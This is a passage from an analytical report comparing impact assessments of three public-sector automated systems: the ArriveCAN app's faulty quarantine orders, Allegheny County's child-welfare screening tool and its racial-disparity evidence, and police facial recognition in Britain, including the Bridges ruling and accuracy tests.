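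The form probably printed the first statement once the score had put ArriveCAN in Level II, since the wording is identical to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's general rule for Levels I and II. If so, the statement describes what the directive allowed, not how the app worked. Even so, officials' expectation that an officer would check the app's results helped keep the level low, and at that level the directive did not require anyone to check them.

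A Level III rating would have required a human to make the final decision. This might not have prevented the later failure, because officially an officer already decided who had to quarantine. But it would have given reviewers a specific rule to test the software against. Outsiders had little chance of testing it themselves because, according to Global News, the AIA described the technology as a trade secret, and the government usually refuses requests for details about trade secrets.

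### How version 3.0 sent the orders

The border agency released version 3.0 of ArriveCAN on 28 June 2022. This version had a fault that affected people who used the app on an Apple device, selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and came back later to finish it.

ArriveCAN normally used earlier results to work out whether each traveller was exempt from quarantine. It set a field called "quarantine_exempted" to "true" if the traveller had valid proof of vaccination or a medical exemption, or was a child accompanied by a fully vaccinated adult. When someone returned to a saved form, version 3.0 did not complete this calculation and left the field at its default value, "false". The traveller would then end up on the list of people who had to quarantine, even if the software that read vaccination certificates, which officials had assessed, worked perfectly.

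At the border, the officer looked at a different program, the Contact Trace Desktop App, which did not use the faulty field and made its own calculation. It correctly showed the traveller as vaccinated and exempt, so the officer let them through without ordering a quarantine. But ArriveCAN updated its exemption field only when an officer changed something on the screen. These officers saw nothing that needed changing, so the error stayed in ArriveCAN.

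After the traveller entered Canada, ArriveCAN used the wrong value to send notifications and emails instructing the traveller to quarantine and report any symptoms, or risk a fine of up to $5,000. If the traveller did not respond, health agency staff could phone to check compliance, but their data contained the same error. Some travellers told a newspaper that an enforcement officer had confirmed the order by phone. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) mentions this account but did not verify it.

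The error also stopped people from travelling again. While ArriveCAN listed someone as in quarantine, it would not accept a new submission from them, and anyone who arrived at the border without one could be fined $5,000. The same notes cite a news report about a resident of a border community who gave up regular trips across the border for this reason.

The border agency identified the fault on 14 July, 16 days after the release, and had repaired it by 20 July. According to Global News, the health agency received a list of the affected travellers on 25 July and emailed them the next day to say that they did not have to quarantine. It sent a second email on 4 August. Anyone who arrived on or before 11 July and obeyed the order would have completed the 14 days before the first email.

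Nobody knows how many people obeyed. Some may have ignored the messages because an officer had just told them they were free to go. For those who stayed at home, the assessment was wrong to describe the impact as "reversible", because withdrawing the order could not give them back two weeks of their time. Lawyers disagreed about whether an unjustified order to stay at home amounted to unlawful detention. Carissima Mathen, a constitutional law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that she was not sure it reached the level of a constitutional breach, since the problem was fairly short-lived and the government had tried to fix it.

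### What the Privacy Commissioner found

One complaint led to an investigation under Canada's Privacy Act, which requires federal institutions to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use in decisions about people is accurate. The border agency argued that it had collected the data for the health agency's use, not its own. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this because the border agency controlled the app, which had in effect decided both to instruct the travellers and to report them for enforcement. The Commissioner also held that the duty of accuracy covers information a system generates about a person, such as the exemption field, as well as information the person supplies. In May 2023 he concluded that the border agency had broken the law in its testing, its use of human review and its handling of corrections.

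#### Testing

The agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on version 3.0 before release, along with over 2,700 regression cases, which repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. It replied to the Commissioner that "Reasonableness cannot be equated to perfection" and that no tester can find every error in advance.

The Commissioner agreed, but pointed out that the agency had not shown the fault to be unusual or unforeseeable. Saving a form and returning to it later is a normal use of a save button. In his view, an agency should first identify the wrong results that would hurt people most, then test rigorously for errors that could produce them. By that standard, the number of tests is little evidence that the testing was adequate. The agency later added 100 regression cases for the save function, automated tests, checks on the live app and more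 testers, so it was evidently capable of running a test of this kind.

The agency also blamed the pace of the pandemic. The government renewed its emergency orders every 30 or 60 days, and the agency said the constant changes had forced it to compromise on good practice. The Commissioner would allow some latitude early in a crisis, but version 3.0 came out more than two years after the launch, and the agency identified no urgent new rule behind the error. In his testimony, Malone traced the fault to a more ordinary cause, an update that added an advance customs declaration to the Apple version of the app.

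The Auditor General of Canada's *ArriveCAN* (2024), an audit of how the government managed the project, raises further doubts about the testing. The auditors examined 25 major releases and found no evidence of user testing for 12, incomplete results for 10, and complete results for only three. They cite version 3.0 as an example of what can go wrong without proof of testing, but do not specify what records existed for it. Their finding is consistent with the agency's count of 4,500 test cases, since an agency can run thousands of scripted checks and keep poor records of whether real users could complete the form.

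The auditors also found that the two agencies had no formal agreement on their roles until July 2021, and that each thought the other was responsible for setting up the project's governance. The health agency did no risk management in that period. Three months after the agreement, it published an AIA for software that the other agency had built and its officers used. This division of work may explain why the AIA relied on the officers' review without establishing whether that review controlled the messages.

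#### Human review

As a safeguard in the AIA, the government intended an officer to take part in every decision to quarantine someone. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada called this an important positive feature, but objected that the software could send an order that no officer had made.

He said an effective check would require the officer to take some positive step, such as selecting an option or signing a form, and the system to record the information the officer relied on. Only that step should trigger the consequences. In ArriveCAN, the order went out by default unless an officer changed the record. Human review can't protect people if the system can act without it, however careful the reviewer is. The border officers reached the right decision in these cases, but it had no effect on the order. The usual worries about human review, that reviewers are inattentive or trust the computer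 too much, did not apply to them.

#### Complaints and corrections

The border agency already knew that the app could send wrongful quarantine notices. Since at least 27 April 2022, its contact page had offered a form for people who received them "even though you qualified as fully vaccinated at the border". Since May, support staff had told callers with this problem to ignore the messages and explain the situation when an enforcement officer phoned. The agency attributed those earlier cases to user error and told Global News that there had been only isolated problems before version 3.0.

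The form and the telephone lines did eventually reveal the new fault. The agency argued that monitoring the data would probably not have revealed it sooner, because the error affected only 0.5% of submissions in that period. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted this, but thought that a rise in complaints about such a serious matter should have led to a solution within days. The instructions to support staff may have contributed to the delay, because staff who already had an answer for these callers had less reason to ask why there were suddenly more of them. Several travellers told Global News that they had reached only automated messages or agents who could not discuss the issue.

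The Commissioner recommended that the agency correct the false entries in its database. The agency refused in February 2023, saying that the border measures had ended, that it no longer used the data and would delete them after two years, and that the travellers had already received an explanation. The Commissioner feared that another part of government might still rely on the entries, for example to issue fines. On 30 May 2023, the day his report went to Parliament, the agency told him it had corrected the entries.

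Critics had also feared that contractors without security clearance might have seen travellers' data. In 2026 an investigation by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that 13 contractors had access to the live system and that six of them did not need to see personal information, but it found no evidence that anyone had used or disclosed the data unlawfully.

### Why the harm counts as "not assessed"

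"Not assessed" fits the quarantine orders best of the six possible outcomes. The health agency assessed the software that read vaccination certificates, but the fault arose in the calculation of exemptions and spread through the automatic messages. Those functions made decisions about people, so the directive also called for assessing them and for updating the AIA when they changed.

Officials did consider a vaccinated traveller whom the app failed to recognise, which is close to what happened and makes a case for "partly foreseen". But they imagined a short delay at the border, caused by an unreadable certificate and ended by an officer. They raised the possibility to explain why it was not serious, so it should not be credited as a warning.

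The label "missed" is harder to rule out, because the officials' sentence about reversibility refers to the outputs of the whole platform. Readers could reasonably have taken it as a promise about ArriveCAN in general, and that promise was broken. But the choice of label affects the remedy. If the officials had assessed the exemption calculation and overlooked the danger, the remedy would be better questions or more careful authors. Here the larger mistake was to assess only one of the system's many functions, and then not to update the assessment as the system changed.

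Two months before version 3.0, the border agency already had the contact form on its website for people whom its officers had cleared but its app had not. This undermines the excuse that nobody could have expected such orders. The harm still does not count as foreseen, because the six outcomes are based on what an assessment contains, not on what anyone in government knew.

To update the AIA, officials would have had to answer the question about reversibility again. By then they had complaints from travellers showing that an officer's decision at the border did not always stop the app from sending an order afterwards. The update would probably not have uncovered a fault in a save function, because the questionnaire is not that detailed.

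## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool and its ethics review

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Staff at the county's child protection hotline use the score to help decide which families to investigate. The county commissioned two ethicists to review the tool. Unlike the officials who assessed ArriveCAN, they considered the whole planned system. They named most of the risks that researchers and journalists later examined, including racial disparity, but did not mention parents with disabilities.

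### How the tool scores a family

The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) began using the tool in August 2016. According to DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team that built it. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California, was also on the team. Both co-wrote a study of the tool's effects, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), which explains how the tool works.

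State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. The score can therefore change decisions only on the other reports, which are mostly of neglect and made up 85% of the reports in the study. For these, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

For each child in the household, the software estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses the child's birth record and records about everyone named in the report, including their earlier contact with child protection, the courts, jail and other county services. Race is not an input. The screener sees only the highest score of any child in the home, on a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 20.

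The county's website describes the prediction as a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm", but the tool predicts removal from the home, which is only a proxy for harm. A court can remove a child who was safe at home, and a child can suffer neglect that nobody reports.

If a household scores above 17 and includes a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. By default, the county does not investigate low-scoring households without young children, but a screener can still choose to. The investigators who visit families do not see the score.

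### What the reviewers warned about

The reviewers were Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) discusses nine issues. It was published in April 2017, eight months after the launch, but it discusses a planned tool and cites the developers' papers from early 2016, so the reviewers probably did much of the work before the launch.

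The ethics review first considered consent. The tool uses records that agencies collected for other purposes, often from people who had to provide the information to get a service, so meaningful consent is difficult or impossible. The reviewers considered this less serious than it would be for a tool that scored every newborn, because a call about a child gives the county some reason to look further. They also saw a privacy problem for relatives and other adults whose records affect the score even though the call is not mainly about them.

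The ethics review warned that any threshold would classify some safe children as high risk and some endangered children as low risk. Families labelled high risk could suffer stigma, which might even make neglect more likely, and the stigma would often fall on people who already faced social disapproval.

Dare and Gambrill discussed race at the greatest length. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have had some contact with the child welfare system. If biased decisions had caused part of this difference, a model trained on the records would repeat the bias. They compared this to predictive policing. Police stop young black men more often and so record more offences among them, and software trained on those records then rates them as more dangerous.

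They nevertheless thought that the child protection tool largely escaped this problem. They argued that a police stop does nothing to prevent the next one, whereas a high score leads to a home visit, where a professional can find out how the family is doing and offer help. This argument is persuasive only if an investigation usually helps. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a study of a similar tool in Colorado, describes investigations as sometimes intrusive and traumatic, and an investigation can also end with a child in foster care.

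The remaining four issues were staff training, effective services, monitoring and funding, and they became conditions of the reviewers' approval. Screeners had to learn that a high score is only a prediction, and only trained staff who needed the scores should see them. The county had to leave room for professional judgement, keep its interventions supportive, monitor the tool and avoid using it to cut budgets. Dare and Gambrill also wanted rules for the use of relatives' records.

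Subject to these recommendations, they found the tool "ethically appropriate". They also saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". They argued that the county already had to decide which reports to investigate, so the tool should be compared with the judgement of unaided screeners, who also make mistakes and can be biased.

### The county's response

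Allegheny County DHS accepted most of the conditions in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017). It gave screeners three hours of training, hired two outside evaluators and made it policy that the score should never override a screener's judgement.

The county did not accept that consent and relatives' privacy were relevant concerns, because it already owned the data and screeners could look it up. That may mean the county was allowed to use the records, but the tool changed how often it used them. Before 2016, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the county could not confirm whether a screener had looked at a family's records. The tool now searches them for every report.

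The county also changed a practice that the reviewers had praised. Staff had been required to make a home visit, called a field screen, before deciding whether to formally investigate a household with a child under seven. The developers' early research suggested that these visits reduced racial disparities, a finding that Dare and Gambrill highlighted. When the county introduced the tool, it lowered the age limit to under four, but added other grounds for a mandatory visit and let screeners order more visits at their discretion.

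### Whether the tool made decisions more accurate

Dare and Gambrill's approval depended heavily on the tool's accuracy. They wrote that predictive models make fewer errors than any alternative, including very good professionals. The county hired two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate the tool in practice. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported to the county before the launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards.

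An investigation counted as accurate if the county took further action or received another report about the child within 60 days. The share of investigations that were accurate rose from 42.9% to 46.6% after the tool's launch. Adjusted for earlier trends, the share jumped by about ten percentage points at the launch, then fell by about half a point a month. A decision not to investigate counted as accurate if no new report followed within 60 days. The share of these decisions that were accurate fell from 85.0% to 84.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

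After adjusting for the kinds of families involved, the evaluators estimated that screeners correctly selected about 24 more children a month for investigation, almost all of them white. Screeners also wrongly turned away about 11 more children a month, roughly two-thirds of them Black, though this estimate was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for children aged four to six, and the evaluators suggested this might be because a policy change meant these children no longer had to receive a field screen.

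Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's measure depends on what officials did and whether anyone called again, so it cannot directly show whether children were neglected. They acknowledge that the true rate of neglect is unknown.

Rittenhouse and colleagues counted the cases in which screeners turned a report away and the child then entered foster care within six months. After the tool's launch, such cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of all reports about white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of all reports about Black children. Investigations that did not lead to foster care within six months also became slightly less common overall, but they became more common among the highest-scoring families, whom the county now investigated by default. The researchers argue that some of these families may have received useful services, but their data do not show how many did.

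A study led by Hao-Fei Cheng at Carnegie Mellon University compared the score's accuracy with that of screeners who used it. In the original analysis, a rule based on the score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, against 46.5% for screeners. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports corrected figures, based on better data from the county, of 48.4% for the score and 50.4% for screeners. The team could no longer say which was more accurate. This weakens the reviewers' general claim about predictive models, but it does not show that screeners would do as well without the score.

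### The dispute over racial disparity

The Carnegie Mellon team mainly asked what would have happened if the score alone had decided which children to investigate. In the corrected data, which cover 2016 to 2018, investigating every child with a high score would have included 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners who could see the score chose to investigate 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points, which is less than half the gap the score alone would have produced.

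Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They are right that the comparison can't show how the tool affects families. But it tests the reviewers' warning that the score would reproduce disparities in the records, and it gives the county a reason not to base decisions on the score alone.

Three analyses of the county's data can be used to compare decisions before and after the 2016 launch and see whether families were treated more equally afterward. The table shows how many percentage points more likely Black children were to be investigated, without adjusting for differences between families.

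| Analysis | Years covered | Gap before | Gap after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 2015–2018 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) | 2015–2018 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 3.3 |

All three teams put the gap after the launch between seven and eight points, but they disagree much more about how large it was before. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a longer period before the launch than the other two teams. They also counted reports, classifying a report as Black if it involved at least one Black child, while the others counted individual children. The teams also excluded different cases. Judging how much the tool helped therefore requires deciding which earlier years and cases make the fairest comparison.

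Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared reports with similar scores and circumstances. Before the tool was introduced, Black families were 6.4 percentage points more likely to be investigated, and the tool reduced that gap by about half. The gap narrowed most among the highest-scoring families, from 9.2 points to 3.2. Across all families, the gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly returned, but the reduction among high-scoring families lasted.

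A score with a large racial gap could still reduce the gap in decisions. More Black families receive high scores, so a rule based only on the score would widen the overall gap. But before 2016, screeners had investigated high-scoring Black families more often than white families with the same score. The high-risk default made screeners treat these two groups more alike, mostly, it seems, by leading them to investigate more high-risk white families.

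The gap in foster care also narrowed. Reports about Black children had been 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and this difference fell by 1.9 points. The researchers then used abuse reports, which the county always investigates, to account for other changes over time. The estimated fall was similar, at 1.7 points, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

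Two of the three authors built the tool and have an interest in a data analytics company, as they disclose, which is a reason to examine their assumptions closely. One doubtful assumption is that, as far as they know, the launch did not coincide with related changes in how the county screened or investigated reports. The county's 2017 response describes the change in field screens as accompanying the launch. That change could explain some of the effect they attribute to the tool, or it could have hidden part of the tool's benefit.

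The developers' research centre, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, was more confident. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool evaluation* (2019) reported that the tool and related policies had reduced racial disparities in case openings. The Stanford figures, in which an investigation counted as accurate if it led to further action by the county or another report, help to explain the claim. The share of accurate investigations rose from 39.3% to 46.4% for white children but hardly changed for Black children, at about 47%, which closed the gap.

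A second Stanford evaluation covered an updated version of the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared the 17 months from October 2019 with the period before any tool existed. They found that racial gaps generally narrowed but did not disappear, and that some differences in later outcomes widened. They could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of policy changes or the COVID-19 pandemic.

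The county's account is more favourable. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports "striking alignment" between three studies and a 100% reduction in the gap in removals. But it marks neither that result nor the 32% fall in the gap in investigations as statistically significant. One of the three studies is the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, which randomised screeners' access to a score. Randomisation makes it easier to isolate a tool's effect, and the trial found smaller disparities among low-risk children. But only 4% of the children in the Colorado county's system were Black, so the estimates are imprecise.

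### Wrong scores and the screeners' judgement

Dare and Gambrill expected professional judgement to limit the damage from prediction errors. This expectation was tested by accident when a technical fault caused the tool to show some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how screeners responded in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, screeners generally followed the score more closely after the launch, but were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not find that screeners' willingness to follow the score differed by race in a way that would have added to existing injustice.

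This is good evidence that the safeguard worked to some extent, unlike in ArriveCAN, where the officer's correct decision could not stop the order. It is weaker evidence that the safeguard would work against serious faults, because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, only a small fraction of reports had wrong scores and most of those were close to the correct ones.

Other research on child welfare also suggests that workers do not simply obey such tools. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, considered extreme ones and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they often said that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and had too little information about its present situation.

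### The 2023 audit and parents with disabilities

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights cases, published an audit of the tool in 2023. *The Devil is in the Details* examines how technical choices by the tool's designers, such as which records to use and how to turn predictions into one household score, could work as policy decisions.

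The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, summarises three of the criticisms: a family's score can rise because of other people connected with the family, the tool collects too much data, and families cannot amend past records. The data include behavioural health records, which often reveal a disability. HRDAG (2023) quotes an Associated Press article in which the auditors objected that some indicators cast "permanent suspicion" on families and gave them no recourse.

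The Associated Press investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, had also found that families and their lawyers could not see the scores. A parent therefore can't tell whether an old record of mental health treatment contributed to an investigation, and can't challenge a score they haven't seen. The county's restriction follows advice from the reviewers, Dare and Gambrill, to limit who sees the scores. They wanted to protect families from stigma, but did not discuss whether families should see their own scores.

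HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) lists a March 2023 Associated Press article on how the tool might flag parents with disabilities. The AP also reported that the US Justice Department had taken an interest in the tool, but that interest is not a finding of discrimination. A higher score also doesn't prove that the county investigated a disabled parent it would otherwise have left alone, because screeners can disagree with the score. The Stanford and Rittenhouse studies cannot settle whether the tool discriminates against disabled parents, since they compare families by race, and in one case by age, but not by disability.

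The AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* also says the audit found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families. Black families were investigated at higher rates, but this was already true before 2016, and none of the three before-and-after comparisons shows that the gap grew.

The same design can disadvantage poorer families. De-Arteaga and colleagues are concerned that the tool can use more records on people who have asked the government for help. A family that pays for private treatment may have no comparable records in the county's data.

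### The tool's status and the outcome for each risk

The tool still appears to be in use. In September 2026 the county described it in the present tense on its website and said the department had helped other places considering similar tools. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the version introduced in July 2019 as the most recent. They also report that Oregon stopped using a child welfare algorithm and that California abandoned plans for one, in both cases partly because of concerns about race.

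Allegheny County did commission a new review when it planned to use prediction in a separate programme for families with newborns. The county DHS's *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) answers the two outside experts who examined that programme. Dare and Gambrill had approved scoring after a call partly because it did not happen at birth, so their review could not have covered the new programme.

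| Risk | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Foreseen | The errors that the reviewers described occurred, though both kinds seem less common overall than before the tool |
| Racial disparity | Foreseen in the scores; unrealised in decisions | The scores reproduced a large gap, but there is no good evidence that the gap in investigations widened |
| Stigma | Unrealised | The auditors argued that the design casts lasting suspicion on families, but the studies did not measure stigma |
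| Lack of consent | Foreseen | The county uses the records without asking families, but does not consider this a harm |
| Use of relatives' records | Partly foreseen | The reviewers worried about relatives' privacy, the auditors about the effect on the family's score |
| Scores distorted by a technical fault | Partly foreseen | The reviewers expected prediction errors, not a fault in the software |
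| Old records that families cannot challenge | Partly foreseen | The reviewers knew that past contact could inflate a score, but did not discuss a right to correct it |
| Higher scores for disabled parents | Missed | The review does not mention disability |
| Ineffective services or budget cuts | Unrealised | No study has shown either, but the evaluations did not measure the quality of services |

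The outcome for racial disparity is the most contested. The review's test was whether the tool does better or worse than screeners without it, and on that test the evidence favours the county, by a margin that depends on how one measures the years before 2016. If the developers' results are right, the gap in decisions shrank because people corrected the score, which could count as averting the harm. However, screeners had discretion in the original plan, so the county did not change the system in response to a discovered danger. Black families are still investigated more often and the tool helps to select them, so a critic could call the harm foreseen without qualification, but that would hold the tool responsible for a gap that existed before it.

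## Facial recognition in British policing

In April 2017, shortly before it began a trial of live facial recognition, South Wales Police stated in an equality impact assessment that the software could not affect people differently because of their race or sex. In Allegheny County, by contrast, Dare and Gambrill had written more about race than about any other risk. The Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the force had not done enough to check whether its statement was right. Later tests found that false matches can fall mostly on Black and Asian people, depending on a setting that the police control.

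### How the software matches faces

In live facial recognition, police mount cameras on a van or a pole and scan everyone who walks past. The software converts the features of each face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for each face on a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software alerts an operator, who compares the two pictures. If the operator agrees that they match, officers nearby may stop the person.

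Investigators use retrospective facial recognition after an event to compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with a stored collection of faces. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), British forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photographs taken in custody. A trained operator and then an investigator review the list of candidates that the software returns. Officers can also photograph someone in the street and search for the face immediately, as US immigration agents do with the app Mobile Fortify.

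Errors affect different people in the two main uses of facial recognition, live and retrospective. A false match by a live camera can lead police to stop a passer-by, while one in a retrospective search can make a suspect of someone who was nowhere near the crime but whose photograph is in the database because police once detained them.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more of the people the police are looking for. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) measured both kinds of error for NeoFace, the software that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police use. At a threshold of 0.60, it recognised 89% of people on the watchlist, and he estimated that with a watchlist of 10,000 pictures it would wrongly flag about 1 in 6,000 of the other people who walked past.

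Suppose that 60,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk past cameras near a stadium, along with 20 who are. The software would correctly flag about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 10 of the 60,000, so 10 of its 28 alerts would be false. If only two people on the watchlist were in the crowd, about 10 of 12 alerts would be false, although the software would be no less accurate than before. At a threshold of 0.56, it would find about 19 of the 20, but the number of false alerts would rise to about 39. (Mansfield measured the lower threshold with slightly stricter rules for detecting faces, so the comparison is approximate.)

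### What South Wales Police assessed

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took the force to court over two of these deployments, in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside an arms fair in March 2018.

His lawyers quoted the equality assessment in their written argument, Squires, Wills and Goulding's *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (2020). The force had reasoned that the software could not have a "differential impact" because it does not define a person's race or sex. The lawyers objected that this ruled out only direct discrimination, such as using the cameras to target Black people. The force had not considered indirect discrimination, which would occur if the force scanned everyone the same way but the software made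 more mistakes with some groups than others.

The force called the document an "Initial Assessment" and never wrote a fuller one. The High Court, which heard the case first, accepted this in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019) because more work could follow as the trial developed.

South Wales Police wrote a privacy impact assessment in February 2018, nine months after its facial recognition trial began, and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that October. The law requiring a DPIA took effect only in May 2018, so the force did not break that law by starting the trial without one. But it had assessed neither privacy nor indirect discrimination when it scanned shoppers in December 2017.

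As the Court of Appeal describes it, the DPIA explained how the cameras worked and said that the force intended to scan as many people as possible. It acknowledged that the public might find this intrusive and discussed the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It also set time limits for keeping data. For example, the software deleted the measurements of unmatched faces immediately, and the force kept the video for 31 days. A lawyer for the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, told the court that the DPIA failed to address racial and gender bias and did not deal adequately with what a false match could mean for an innocent person.

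### The Bridges ruling

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted three of Bridges's five grounds and rejected two.

| Bridges's argument | Result | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The legal rules gave the police too much discretion | Succeeded | They did not sufficiently limit whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras |
| The intrusion was disproportionate, counting everyone scanned | Failed | The effect on each person was negligible, and adding people together did not give it more weight |
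| The DPIA was defective | Succeeded | It wrongly assumed that the force would respect Article 8, so it did not address the risks from the excessive discretion |
| The force's policy document on sensitive data was inadequate | Failed | Both deployments came before the law required one, and the force had since revised it to follow new guidance |
| The force had not met its equality duty | Succeeded | It had never checked whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex |

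The DPIA therefore failed because of a legal mistake about privacy. The court did not rule on the complaint that the DPIA ignored bias, which fell outside the ground Bridges had argued. The intrusion on privacy counts as partly foreseen because the force recognised the general danger but did not recognise that it would arise from officers' freedom to choose the people and places to watch.

Bias was relevant to the force's public sector equality duty. The force relied on figures from one of its officers, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed a year of deployments up to June 2018. The software had produced 290 alerts, of which 208 (72%) were false. White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones, and Edgell concluded he had seen no bias.

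The court said these figures could not be used to determine whether the system was racially biased, because nobody knew the racial make-up of the crowds. If 98.5% of the people scanned were white, the false alerts were proportionate, but if 99.5% were white, people from other groups received about three times their proportionate share of the false alerts. The force could not check the make-up of the crowds because it had deleted the data on everyone who did not match. Deleting the data protected those people's privacy, but meant the force would need a separate test for bias.

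The force also pointed out that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it, which the High Court had called an important failsafe. The Court of Appeal replied that people also misidentify faces, and that human review did not excuse the force from finding out about its software. The force also could not rely on the manufacturer, which said its training data covered a wide range of ethnicities but refused to release the details.

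The court found that the force had no good basis for the answer it gave in its 2017 equality assessment, but did not decide whether the software was biased. Bridges had not claimed that it was, and the judges had no evidence that this product treated groups differently. They declined to choose between an expert who said that such systems often have a bias and the manufacturer's employee who defended this one. It is therefore unknown whether the assessment missed a harm or was right to deny one.

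The judges declared that the force had acted unlawfully, but they did not ban the technology. South Wales Police stopped using live cameras after the ruling. ITV News reported in *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) that the force announced their return in April 2023 after an independent test.

### The 2023 test of live cameras

Mansfield carried out that test for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. About 400 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, walked past police cameras at five deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The NPL knew who the volunteers were, so it could count errors by ethnicity and sex, which South Wales Police could not do with its crowds. The NPL later replayed the video and compared the volunteers' faces with 178,000 custody photographs of other people, so any match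 was false.

The table shows how many volunteers the software wrongly matched at least once. White people accounted for 45% of the walks past the cameras, Black people for 29% and Asian people for 26%.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The excess of false matches among Black volunteers was statistically significant at a threshold of 0.56. Mansfield found no significant difference by ethnicity, sex or age at 0.60 and above, and he recommended that police use at least 0.60 where they could. At 0.60, the software correctly recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of white and 86% of Black volunteers on the watchlist, but these differences were not significant. Black women had the lowest rate, at 83%.

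The police case for live cameras relies on these results. A police summary of the research, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, emphasises that the software has settings at which differences between groups are not statistically significant. The risk to any one person is also low. With a setting of 0.60, a watchlist of 10,000 and a crowd with the same ethnic mix as the volunteers, about 1 in 3,300 non-white passers-by would be wrongly flagged, even if every false alert fell on someone who was not white.

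But a test in which the software wrongly matched only seven people can easily fail to detect a real difference. All seven were Black or Asian. If everyone had been equally likely to be wrongly matched, there would have been about a 1.5% chance that none of the seven was white. This rough calculation exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because it tests a pattern already visible in the results, and it does not overturn Mansfield's finding. With so few wrong matches, however, the test cannot establish that the software is free of bias at 0.60. The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* (2025) reports an academic's similar objection that the sample was too small.

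Even a low rate of false alerts can produce many of them when police scan enough faces. Wilding and Boffey report in *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* that police scanned nearly 5 million faces in one year, twice as many as the year before. At a rate of 1 in 6,000, that would mean about 800 false alerts, although the true number depends on each force's watchlists and settings.

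Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police suspended its live facial recognition cameras after researchers found they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other groups. This difference could arise without any false alerts. If the software finds wanted Black people more reliably than wanted white people, police may arrest a larger share of them.

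The figures therefore support the claim that differences at a threshold of 0.60 are small in absolute terms, but not that there are none. The police argument also depends on forces keeping the threshold high. The software usually lets them change it, and when a higher threshold on the Police National Database produced fewer leads, forces persuaded police chiefs to reverse the change.

### The test of the Police National Database

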